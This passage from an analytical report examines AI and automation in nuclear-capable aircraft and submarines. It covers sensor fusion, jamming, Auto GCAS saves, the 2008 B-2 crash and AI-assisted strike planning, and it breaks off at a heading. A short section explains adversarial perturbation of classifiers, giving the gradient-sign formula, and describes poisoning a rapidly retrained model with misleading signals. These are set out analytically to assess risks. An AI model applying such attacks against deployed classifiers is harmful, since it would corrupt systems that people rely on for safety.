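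Fast retraining would be useful, since an enemy can change a radar's settings faster than analysts can rewrite a library. But the announcement doesn't give error rates or the number of emitters, or describe how hard the ambiguous cases were. The model's identification is "independent" in the sense that it is shown alongside the existing one. Both presumably use the same antennas, so a receiver fault could make both identifications wrong, and their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than the two-sensor calculation suggests.

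Overwatch is also not close to entering service, and the Jerusalem Post reported that its sources did not know how long fielding would take. A Lockheed Martin spokesperson confirmed to Breaking Defense that the company paid for Overwatch from its own research budget, without a specific Air Force contract. The Jerusalem Post also reported that the pilot still reviews the result and is responsible for the decision.

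The X-62A, the experimental F-16 from the dogfight trials, has moved from flying on supplied information to using a sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent carried out 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights, using targeting data from an operational sensor. The agent therefore had to cope with the noise and gaps that simulators usually simplify. Intercepting a cooperative aircraft over a test range is still easier than finding a hostile one among many, and the X-62A has no nuclear role.

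France's air force and carrier-based Rafale fighters can deliver the ASMPA nuclear missile. They can also carry Talios, a pod with daylight and infrared cameras and a laser, which crews use to find, identify and mark targets at long range. Thales, the pod's manufacturer, has said that its machine learning can pick out objects in images much faster than a person can. That claim concerns conventional targeting and reconnaissance. A crew delivering a nuclear missile to coordinates fixed in advance would have little need of this capability.

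CortAIx is Thales's AI organisation, which the company calls an "accelerator" in the business sense. Saalman writes that India's Rafales feature "the Thales' cortAIx accelerator", which sounds like a computer on the aircraft. The statement is better read as a sign that Thales is developing AI for its sensors than as proof that Indian jets carry such a device.

The next major version of the Rafale, the F5 standard, is due in the 2030s. French officials plan for it to carry the ASN4G, a hypersonic nuclear missile, and to fly with an uncrewed combat aircraft. They and the manufacturers also promise much greater capacity to collect, share and process data, with AI to help the crew. The uncrewed aircraft could help locate a target by observing it from a second angle, but it would add a datalink that an enemy could try to jam.

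### Claims about bombers

There is less public information on bombers. For the B-21, the new American stealth bomber, the most useful evidence is an August 2025 memo about who should crew the aircraft, by General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* quotes it from Aviation Week. Bussiere lists "sensor management" among the skills the aircraft demands. TWZ's journalists infer that the bomber may have an AI agent that could advise whether to attack, jam or avoid a threat. The memo supports the narrower conclusion that the Air Force expected a person to manage the sensors, even if software helps.

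Older American bombers may also receive fused data. Aviation Today described the B-2 as compatible with the datalink that F-35s use among themselves. For the B-52H, Saalman lists AgilePods, which are interchangeable sensor pods, with "AI-driven sensor payloads". Her list covers areas where AI "may have been" or is being integrated into US nuclear forces, so it does not establish that a B-52H on nuclear duty carries an AgilePod. Identifying other aircraft could matter more aboard bombers if the US Air Force gives them a role in air-to-air combat, an option Trevithick (2026) describes in *USAF Confirms Bombers Could Have A Major Air-To-Air Combat Role*.

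China's H-6N bomber can carry a nuclear-armed ballistic missile, and its planned H-20 is a stealth bomber. Saalman writes that both "may have some level of AI inclusion", including software that fuses sensor data. Her source is an article on the website 19FortyFive about the H-20, which China has yet to show in public. Her executive summary states without qualification that China has integrated decision making and situational awareness in the two bombers. The evidence supports only the more cautious wording, which is an analyst's inference. The evidence is stronger for the supporting industry. Citing a Chinese newspaper, Saalman reports that the state-owned missile maker CASIC began work as early as 2015 on deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars.

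Russia's modernised Tu-160M and Tu-95MSM bombers have new radars, navigation equipment and cockpit displays, according to their makers and the Russian defence ministry. New sensors and computers make it possible to combine sensor data better. But the claims describe replacement equipment, so inferring that the bombers use machine learning would be speculation.

### What the crew no longer sees

Fusion helps a crew because thirty-five symbols are easier to use than hundreds of separate reports, and a lone pilot could not match the reports by hand. But a symbol based on one report that is half a minute old can look as sharp as one based on six sensors that agree. The pilot cannot see which sensor supplied the identification, how old the data are, what the second most likely identification was, or whether two sources disagreed, unless the designers add this information to the display.

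The most serious loss when software combines sensor data is evidence that the sources disagree. Suppose a radar signal matches a hostile fighter while a datalink report marks the same aircraft as friendly. A crew that saw both would know that something was wrong and might look for a matching error. Software that combines them may show only the answer that scored slightly higher. It may also show "unknown", which a crew could read as meaning that no sensor had provided useful information.

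The combined picture also hides the thresholds behind its labels. The F-35 has an assistant for rules of engagement, the orders on when a pilot may fire. The pilot can program how much evidence the assistant needs, and it reports when an object has met that standard. This gives a person control over the setting, at least before the fight. In combat, confidence levels of 94% and 96% might produce different labels, although the evidence is practically the same. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the crew query the system. Aviation Today reported that F-35 pilots can ask for particular information or targets, and that raw sensor data from other jets help to answer them. But a pilot has to suspect a problem before asking, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely.

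A submarine operator can still watch the unfused sound on a "waterfall" display, which shows bearing across the screen and time down it, and can listen through headphones. Operators can keep doing this when software ranks contacts, as long as the crew has enough people trained to do it. In a case like the Newport News collision, a tool that wrongly ranked the approaching ship as harmless would have made matters worse.

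Fusion software doesn't choose the target of a nuclear weapon, which is specified in the order to use it, but its errors can mislead a crew about nearby threats. An SSBN's crew that mistakes a trawler for a hunting submarine may leave its patrol area or make noise getting away, and a bomber's crew may turn away from a radar that isn't there. In a crisis, an opponent who saw the manoeuvre would have to guess the reason for it.

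### Jamming and deception

Jamming drowns a signal in noise, which increases R, the variance of the measurement in the Kalman filter. If the radar's typical error in the earlier example grows from 100 to 900 metres, K falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the estimate moves only 40 metres towards a measurement that differs by 400. The track then relies mostly on predictions. As these become less certain, the gates widen, so more reports fall into the wrong ones. This assumes that the software detects the jamming. If it still uses an error of 100 metres, K stays at 0.9 and the estimate follows the noise.

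Fusion is a good defence against jamming of one kind of sensor. Lemons and colleagues argue that tracks survive better when sensors cover different parts of the spectrum, since an enemy who jams the radar leaves the infrared cameras working. This argument holds only if the sensors fail separately, and cloud can hide an aircraft from the infrared cameras while the radar is jammed.

Deception supplies a false signal that looks real. A jammer can record a radar pulse and send it back ten microseconds late, which makes the aircraft appear 1.5 kilometres farther away. A submarine can release a decoy that plays the sound of a submarine. A ship can broadcast a false name and position on the public tracking system that merchant vessels use. Deception raises the chance of an alarm when no threat is present, which lowers the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule. A ratio measured in peacetime trials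 therefore overstates how strongly the same alarm indicates a threat when an opponent is trying to trigger it.

Learned classifiers can be harder to fool with older countermeasures such as flares. TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* reports a claim by Chinese researchers in August 2026 that their model recognises the heat of the two jets' engines with over 90% accuracy and that flares do not mislead it. The model was tested in a laboratory simulation, and the account is second-hand. The accuracy figure also means little without the share of decoys in the test. The claim is still broadly plausible, because a flare differs from an engine in shape, spectrum and movement, and a network can use all three at once.

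The same classifiers are open to newer tricks. A trained network divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and a small change in the right direction can carry an input across a boundary. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate that direction:

altered input = input + ε × sign(slope of the network's error)

The slope shows whether slightly increasing each pixel or frequency would make the network more wrong, and ε is small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. The trick also works on physical objects. In 2018, American researchers put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign.

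A precise attack on a submarine's sonar classifier is difficult because the attacker would have to produce the altered sound with real machinery, send it through water that distorts it, and do so without a copy of the classifier. A cruder attack, such as using a pump to add a fishing boat's tones to a submarine's noise, needs no calculation and might also fool a person.

Rapid retraining gives an enemy another way to deceive the system. If software labels unfamiliar signals automatically and a model learns them before the next flight, an enemy could transmit misleading signals in peacetime for the model to learn. Lockheed Martin's announcement of Overwatch does not describe a safeguard against this. The obvious safeguard is to have an analyst check every new label, which would use up some of the time that automation saves. An intruder could also tamper with the aircraft's software or data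 files. DOT&E reports that the F-35's testers carried out only three of the nine cyber tests scheduled for fiscal year 2025, mainly because the team had lost too many people.

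## When the machine takes over in an emergency

Steering software and fused displays are designed for a crew that is awake and able to correct them, but in some emergencies the crew can't do so. A fighter pilot may black out in a hard turn, and a submarine with a jammed stern plane can pass its safe depth before the crew has worked out what is wrong. For such cases, engineers build systems that take the controls without waiting for an order. The best-documented is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has on two dual-capable fighters, the F-16 and the F-35A.

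### How long a crew has

Take a submarine moving at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, with its bow stuck 10 degrees down.

rate of descent = speed × sine of the angle = 10 × sin 10° ≈ 1.7 metres per second

If the boat is 100 metres above its depth limit, it reaches the limit in 58 seconds. The crew has less time than that to act, because a heavy boat keeps sinking after they respond. Suppose that reversing the propulsor and blowing water out of the ballast tanks slows the descent evenly to zero over one minute, during which the boat sinks another 52 metres. If the crew starts after 20 seconds, the boat stops after sinking 87 metres in total, but if they start after 30 seconds, it passes the limit. The recovery figures are invented, but any large submarine has this problem, and a few seconds of confusion can decide whether it stops in time.

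A jet has much less time. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, it loses 100 metres of height every second, so from 1,500 metres it hits the ground in 15 seconds. Some of those seconds belong to the recovery:

height lost in the pull-up = speed² ÷ net upward acceleration × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

In a 5-g pull-up, the wings lift five times the aircraft's weight. A fifth of that lift cancels gravity, which leaves about 39 metres per second squared of acceleration to bend the path upwards, and the jet loses roughly 140 metres before it is level. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright, it loses another 200 metres. The last safe height to begin the recovery is therefore about 340 metres, which the jet reaches between 11 and 12 seconds after the start of the dive.

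Hard turns drain blood from a pilot's brain and can cause a blackout called G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC). The blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs another 15 seconds to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A pilot who blacked out at the top of this dive would come round just too late to pull out safely, and the aircraft would crash 12 seconds before the pilot had fully recovered.

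The US Navy's Super Hornets, which have no nuclear role today, carry a system that warns the pilot of rising ground and gives guidance on avoiding it. The system does not fly the aircraft, so it cannot help an unconscious pilot. The Navy told Congress that an automatic version could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades, and it now plans to install one, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports.

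### How Auto GCAS recovers a jet

NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists four things the system needs: a navigation system, a digital map of terrain heights, algorithms that judge whether a collision is coming, and an autopilot to avoid it. The navigation system locates the jet on the map. The software then predicts the path the jet would take if it began its escape now, and compares that path with the ground ahead. If the path clears the ground with room to spare, the pilot is in no immediate danger, even in a steep dive.

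The system acts when the jet's predicted escape path would enter a buffer zone above the terrain. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's own magazine, that the system first prompts the pilot, then takes over if the pilot does nothing. The autopilot rolls the jet upright, pulls it into a 5-g climb and returns control once the path is safe. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the manoeuvre comes "at the last instance" and that the pilot can override it.

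Shapiro also describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground, the jet automatically rolled upright and climbed. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled back harder on the stick himself.

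The label "human on the loop" fits Auto GCAS only while the pilot is conscious. A disoriented pilot can in principle watch the system and stop it, but when the pilot blacks out, nobody is watching and the software alone controls the aircraft for several seconds.

Its designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, which means it must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapon delivery or air combat. Third, it must prevent a collision. The FAA VAIL Project, which explains the system for civil aviation, supports this order by noting that pilots switch off a system that constantly interrupts them, which leaves them unprotected.

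Rough arithmetic supports the ranking. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), an article based on interviews with the Air Force Safety Center, reports that the system has saved 11 F-16s since 2014, or about 1.4 a year. Suppose 600 equipped F-16s each fly 200 times a year, for a total of 120,000 flights. If just one flight in a thousand had a needless fly-up, there would be 120 a year, more than 80 for every aircraft saved. Because crashes are rare, Auto GCAS faces the same problem as a sonar classifier looking for rare submarines. It deals with this by waiting until almost no other explanation of the flight path is left.

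The late trigger leaves little room for error in the inputs. If the navigation system puts the jet a kilometre from its true position, the software checks the escape against the wrong hillside. It cannot avoid a new mast missing from the map, and a damaged jet may climb less steeply than the software predicts. Shapiro reports that the Air Force's test campaign, which ended in 2010, produced 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 flights without a failure. This is a strong result, but it rules out only a failure rate above about one in 560 fly-ups (with 95% confidence), and it does not show how the system would perform in conditions the testers did not try.

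Auto GCAS is rule-based automation. It makes its predictions from equations and measured quantities, and none of the official descriptions mentions learning. Some labels can mislead, since Lockheed Martin writes of "autonomous decision making algorithms", and Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), which is sponsored content, presents the system under the heading of AI and autonomy. The modified F-16s of the VENOM programme are a better example of AI in control of a jet. The Air Force has begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with them, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). A learning agent on such a jet may fly for as long as the test lasts and choose among many manoeuvres, whereas Auto GCAS makes only one, under conditions that engineers specified in advance.

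### Which aircraft carry it, and how many people it has saved

The idea dates from the 1980s, and a working version existed in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a faulty analysis. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data in 2003 and found that the earlier study had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. He told Shapiro that once he had added them, it was clear that most deaths in fighters happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults. According to Lockheed Martin, Air Force statistics show that flying an intact aircraft into the ground causes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

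The Air Force put Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014 and began fitting it to F-35As in July 2019, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). In 2022, the Safety Center told Popular Science that about two-thirds of the service's F-16s, nearly all its F-35As and every active F-22 had the system (*How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*). The F-16 version is still being expanded and upgraded, according to an official photograph caption in Teichmann's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). Shapiro mentions that the Air Force also approved the software for some F-15s, a family that includes the dual-capable F-15E, but the Safety Center did not name the F-15 among the equipped fleets.

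The latest official count appears to be from November 2022, when Colonel Matthew Crowell, then the Safety Center's chief of aviation safety, told Cremedas that 15 people were alive because of the system. Cremedas's article lists 14 aircraft, 11 F-16s and three F-22s, which would account for 15 people if one F-16 carried two. Other totals differ slightly. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) also lists 12 F-16s, plus the three F-22s.

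Counting a save means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done, which can be hard, as it was in the three F-22 cases. In 2016 a pilot over the Gulf of Mexico was dropping at 9,400 feet a minute without realising it. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet and he pulled out himself. The Safety Center counts this as a save, although the software never took control. In 2020 an F-22 over Alaska was upside down and accelerating towards the ground at about 600 miles an hour when the system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level. It finished the recovery 2,600 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaska case as a save. The F-22's version of the system works from a fixed minimum height that the pilot sets, and the company says it lacked the data for its usual analysis.

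Even by the strictest count, the system has saved around a dozen people, and no other automation on a nuclear-capable aircraft can be credited with as many. Almost all of the evidence comes from the F-16. None of these totals includes an F-35, the aircraft that now carries the B61-12, so the public record shows that the system is installed on the F-35 but contains little about how it has performed there.

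### The 2008 B-2 crash

Auto GCAS works when its data are correct. On 23 February 2008, a B-2 stealth bomber crashed on take-off from Andersen Air Force Base on Guam because its flight control computers received false data and corrected for a danger that did not exist.

The investigation traced the cause to moisture in the port transducer units, sensors that measure air pressure. The moisture distorted their readings during calibration. As a result, the computers calculated a wrong airspeed and a negative angle of attack, according to the Air Force statement in Space War's *B-2 Accident Report Released* (2008). The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and a negative one suggests that the nose is dropping.

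Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation, explained the sequence to reporters, including one from Stars and Stripes. The computers showed the pilots a speed of 140 knots, enough to fly, but the bomber was moving more slowly. As the pilots lifted off, the computers calculated that the aircraft was going into a nosedive and raised the nose by 30 degrees. At that angle and low speed, the B-2 lost lift and stalled. Both pilots ejected just after the left wing struck the ground. The Air Force put the loss at $1.4 billion.

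Some B-2 crews and technicians knew that turning on the sensors' heating would evaporate the moisture, but that knowledge had not spread through the force. AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that the crash would probably not have happened if it had spread. AVweb's *B-2 Crash Caused By Waterlogged Sensors* notes that the step was also missing from the standard checklist.

The B-2's computers were doing ordinary fly-by-wire work, but the lesson applies to emergency systems because they make the same kind of sudden correction. Raising the nose is right for an aircraft that is diving at a safe speed. A "do no harm" rule against steep pull-ups at low speed would have been unreliable on Guam, because the airspeed reading was also wrong. Protection has to come from a source that moisture in those sensors cannot affect, such as the inertial system's measure of acceleration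 along the runway.

Auto GCAS has some advantages over the B-2's software in this respect. It acts for only a few seconds at a time, and a pilot can override it. But the override helps little near the ground, because a pilot who gets an unexpected pull-up just after take-off has only a second or two to decide whether the danger is real.

### Incapacitated crews on other aircraft and submarines

A ground-collision system for bombers would be harder to build. A heavy aircraft that could safely pull only 2 g would lose about 550 metres pulling out of the same 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, four times as much as the fighter. The software would therefore have to act much earlier and would interrupt more safe low flying. One remedy is to calculate several escapes, such as a turn to each side as well as a climb, and to act only when the last of them is about to become impossible. *Multi-Path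 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* and Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests*, both theses at the Air Force Institute of Technology, report flight tests of this approach. They are research projects, and neither is evidence that a bomber carries such a system.

Software that only pulls the nose up may also fail to save an aircraft if another control is wrongly set. In July 2008 a B-52 bomber crashed into the sea north-west of Guam, killing all six people aboard. Air Combat Command's *B-52 accident report released* (2009) attributes the crash to the stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, which was set 4.5 to 5 degrees nose-down while the aircraft descended at low altitude. Software that used only the elevator might not have overcome that setting. It would also have had to recognise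 the fault and reset the stabiliser.

Avoiding one collision is also a much smaller task than replacing a crew for the rest of the flight. Auto GCAS hands the jet back after each recovery, even if the pilot is still unconscious, and it cannot land. Garmin's Autoland, a civil system for light aircraft and small jets, chooses an airport, flies there, radios the control tower and lands. More than 2,500 aircraft have it, with one recorded activation in a real emergency, according to Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026). That was in December 2025 near Denver, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the owner's statement that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take back control. The landing is good evidence that the system works, but no unconscious crew has yet relied on it in a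 real emergency.

The public evidence for anything comparable on nuclear-capable aircraft is thin:

| Platform | Evidence that software can take over from the crew |
|---|---|
| F-16 | Strong for avoiding the ground: official statements and documented saves |
| F-35A | Good: official statements that it is installed, but no published save |
| B-52H, B-2, B-21 | No official statement or maker's claim of automatic rescue. The 2025 memo on B-21 crews does not mention it |
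| Russian Tu-95MSM and Tu-160M, Chinese H-6N | No known official statement or maker's claim. Inferring it from new avionics would be speculation |
| SSBNs | No official statement that software recovers a boat by itself |

Soviet-designed fighters such as the Su-27 have a cockpit button that makes the autopilot level the wings. It helps a disoriented pilot who knows that something is wrong, but an unconscious pilot cannot press it. The lack of public information about Russian and Chinese bombers is weak evidence either way, since both countries publish less about their flight controls than the United States does.

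Submarines with automatic steering may still rely on the crew to order an emergency recovery. The Dreadnought control system is meant to manage pitch, depth and buoyancy, all of which can be used in a recovery, but neither the Royal Navy nor BAE Systems says that it will perform one without an order. The remote diving-safety controls on France's Suffren let the crew respond faster, but someone still has to operate them.

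Navies also have a reason to keep people involved, because an SSBN that blows its tanks needlessly may surface and give away its position, whereas a jet that climbs needlessly loses only a few seconds. The ascent can also be dangerous. In February 2001, the attack submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under the Japanese training ship Ehime Maru while demonstrating an emergency blow, killing nine people aboard the ship. Software following the "do no harm" rule would need data on what was overhead, which passive sonar often cannot provide. A reasonable compromise would let software immediately warn the crew, reverse the planes and reduce speed, but leave the decision to blow the ballast tanks to a person unless the boat was very close to its limit.

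### Control of the vehicle and control of the weapon

A crash is more dangerous when the aircraft is carrying a nuclear weapon. When B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, conventional explosives inside some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Software that keeps an aircraft from flying into a hillside reduces that risk. It needs a position, a map and authority over the control surfaces for a few seconds, but no input from the weapon.

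An emergency system's authority should not extend to weapons. Auto GCAS acts when a pilot fails to respond, which is right when the alternative is a crash, but a lack of response must never count as consent to release a weapon. An unconscious crew cannot give that consent, and the emergency system should have no way to bypass the requirement. The simplest way to ensure this is to leave out any connection through which the takeover software could arm, release or retarget a weapon. Dropping stores to lighten a failing aircraft is a normal emergency measure with conventional bombs, but a person must decide whether to jettison a nuclear one.

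Control of the aircraft and control of the weapon cannot be wholly separate, because a bomb leaves with the speed and direction of the aircraft that drops it. A 5-g pull-up at 200 metres per second swings the flight path upwards by about 11 degrees every second, so a weapon released during the manoeuvre would miss. A takeover should therefore block release until the crew has control again. This connects the flight controls to the weapon, but the connection can only prevent a release.

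Longer takeovers are harder to plan for. Autoland picks a suitable airport nearby, which for an aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon could be an unguarded civilian field or one in another country. Planners would have to choose acceptable bases beforehand and decide what the aircraft should do if it could not reach any of them. Continuing towards the target would be the worst choice, because the aircraft would enter an opponent's airspace with a weapon that nobody aboard could lawfully release, and the opponent could not know that. The problem is simpler for a submarine, because a system that brings it up from a dangerous depth needs no link to its missiles.

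Lockheed Martin and the Air Force do not state in their accounts whether Auto GCAS stays active on a nuclear sortie. Leaving it on could help because such a mission may involve low flying at night with a tired crew, and the flash of a nuclear explosion can blind a pilot. But an enemy is likely to jam satellite navigation, and a needless climb could expose the jet to radar. A pilot could leave the system on and override a needless climb, but only while conscious. The question is unlikely to be settled by experience, because the United States ended its routine airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons in 1968, long before the system existed.

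## Planning missions and preparing aircraft

Auto GCAS predicts a jet's path only a few seconds ahead, while the plan for a bomber's mission covers many hours. Staff officers do most of the planning for a nuclear mission long before a crew takes off. American commanders say openly that they want AI for this work, although they mostly describe help with logistics and with drafting options.

### What goes into a strike plan

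Planners first consider where the target is, how well protected it is, and whether it can move. They then choose a weapon, which largely determines how close the aircraft must fly. A crew has to fly fairly near the target to drop a B61-12 bomb, while a bomber can release cruise missiles from more than a thousand kilometres away. The route must bring the aircraft to the release point on time and with enough fuel to continue, while passing as few air defences as possible.

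Each choice in a mission plan affects the others. A detour around a radar burns more fuel, so the aircraft may need another tanker, which needs a safe place to wait. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account of a US Air Force planning experiment, quotes Colonel John Ohlund on a bomber that could attack from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs different support, such as reconnaissance, refuelling or attacks on air defences. In a nuclear mission, planners should also time flights so that no crew passes close to another weapon's explosion.

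### Finding the safest route

Planners can compare routes by the crew's chance of surviving them. They divide each route into legs and give each leg a risk r, the chance that air defences shoot the aircraft down there if it has survived the earlier legs. The chance of surviving the whole route is the product:

survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

In an invented example, the first route has three legs at 5% risk each and the second has five legs at 2%.

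first route: 0.95³ ≈ 0.86

second route: 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

The planner picks the second. Suppose a mobile missile battery has moved since the last satellite pass, and one of the five legs really carries a 15% risk.

second route in fact: 0.98⁴ × 0.85 ≈ 0.78

The crew would have been safer on the first route. The search was correct for the numbers it had, so a better search would not have helped.

A real map offers too many routes to list. Three choices at each of 20 points give about 3.5 billion. Software instead converts the risk of each leg, r, into a score, −log(1 − r). Because logarithms turn products into sums, the safest route is the one with the lowest total score. The algorithms that find the shortest drive between two towns can therefore find it. They work outwards from the start and drop a partial route once they have found a safer way to the same point. Fuel complicates this because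 a slightly riskier partial route may be worth keeping if it leaves the aircraft with more fuel.

A route finder of this kind is AI under a broad definition that includes planning software, but the basic method dates from the 1950s and involves no machine learning. Machine learning could help estimate the risks, though most of the training data would have to come from simulations because air defences have so rarely fired at stealth bombers.

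The formula also assumes that the risk on a leg does not depend on how the aircraft got there. In practice, a radar that detects a bomber on the second leg can alert missile batteries along the third.

Comparing more routes makes errors in the estimates more harmful. Suppose ten routes all have a true survival chance of 85%, and each estimate is typically off by three percentage points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will average almost 90%, so the planner will choose a route that looks clearly better than the others but isn't. Planners can guard against this by checking how large an error in a single estimate would change their choice. In the earlier example, the second route loses its advantage if the risk on any one leg exceeds about 7%. A planner who cannot rule that out has little reason to prefer that route.

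### Nuclear plans made in advance

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2020) covers preplanned options and adaptive planning. Staffs prepare the preplanned options without the time pressure of a crisis, so that leaders can respond quickly and keep central control. Adaptive planning deals with what the staffs did not foresee and, according to the Air Force, allows leaders to strike mobile, emerging or previously unknown targets as a conflict changes.

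Under doctrine for most operations, lower commanders should adjust their forces as opportunities arise. But what appears to be an older edition of the U.S. Air Force nuclear doctrine gives them "very little flexibility" in carrying out a nuclear plan, because even one nuclear weapon can have strategic effects.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe adaptive targeting as updating and reordering targets when new intelligence arrives or conditions change. They note that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the five essential functions of NC3, the people and systems that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. They read the phrase as a move towards AI tools that continuously generate and re-rank strike options.

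The evidence for that reading is weak. The paper they cite for it appeared in 2021, a year before the review. The requirement to plan adaptively is also older than the review. In a budget document for fiscal year 2020, the U.S. Air Force expected the planning network of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which oversees the American nuclear arsenal, to do both deliberate and adaptive planning. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of NC3 is secret and that they have inferred part of their account.

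They are clearer that commanders and targeting officers would first review and approve any target changes AI might recommend, and any firing solutions it might prepare. In their description of a vessel at sea, updated targeting data arrives by satellite or radio and the onboard network passes it to the relevant systems, so a submarine's crew would not choose the new target.

### AI in the planning tools

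Welsh, writing for the Air Force, explains that national leaders and senior commanders use STRATCOM's Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN) to plan for deliberate and crisis nuclear scenarios. One of its subsystems develops nuclear and conventional attack options. A U.S. Air Force fiscal year 2018 budget document describes an upgrade that would add analysis of a strike's consequences "using proven technologies", a phrase that does not suggest an experiment with machine learning.

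The Air Force is now merging ISPAN with another nuclear planning system. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a commercial summary of the defence budget, lists a request of $75.2 million for development in fiscal year 2026. Defense Daily's *USAF May Recompete Software Applications for STRATCOM System* reports that the Air Force planned to reopen some software contracts to competition over three years. AI companies could then win some of the work, but the functions listed in the budget summary, such as consequence analysis and crisis planning, do not depend on machine learning.

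In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said that if a president asked how to carry out a decision, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) also reports that Cotton wanted AI to help him handle intelligence and track the state of his forces, but not to make decisions. Drafting options faster could give a president more time to think, but it could also lead everyone involved to expect a faster answer.

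Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the same reporter's audience that the risk of corrupted data is a reason to keep a human in the loop. That person's job would be hard, because an officer in the route example who sees 2% beside a leg cannot tell that the figure should be 15% without seeing where it came from and how old it is.

More recent statements concern logistics. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) is an interview with Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, and General Randall Reed of Transportation Command. Despite the headline, they mainly discuss routing and managing aircraft and other assets. Reed's command uses AI to predict where weather or rough seas will slow a movement or force a change of route, and to give Correll options sooner. Correll said that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate"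 about technology for its nuclear forces and would keep a human in the loop for decisions. The interview is good official evidence that AI helps plan movements that support nuclear forces, but not that it chooses their targets.

The best public measurements come from the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, which dealt with conventional warfare. In the second experiment, human staff drew up three plans for attacking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools drew up ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

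The third experiment looks like a large improvement. The best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, against 48% for plans people produced in about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put participants under time pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training. They also replaced the classified networks and data the participants knew with unclassified approximations. The best tool's developers first converted the whole briefing package, about 20 pages, into a form their software could use. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

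Henley adds that the simulation did not fully model weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% figure therefore isn't evidence that developers had fixed the kind of weather error Claude described.

Even with a 97% success rate, the plans would need a lot of checking. If errors are independent, a batch of ten plans has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one bad plan (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). An officer who needed five minutes to check each plan would spend 50 minutes on the batch, about three times as long as the staff in the second experiment took to write their three plans.

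The Pentagon also wants generative AI, which produces new text or other content, to draft operations plans and wargame them. DefenseScoop (2025) reported on Thunderforge, a programme to do this for the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. US Air Force doctrine calls for regional commanders' plans to cover nuclear operations in their region. A Thunderforge draft could therefore influence the conventional part of a plan that also has a nuclear part, even if the software never handled a nuclear target. This is an inference from the doctrine, not a reported use.

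### Changing the plan in flight

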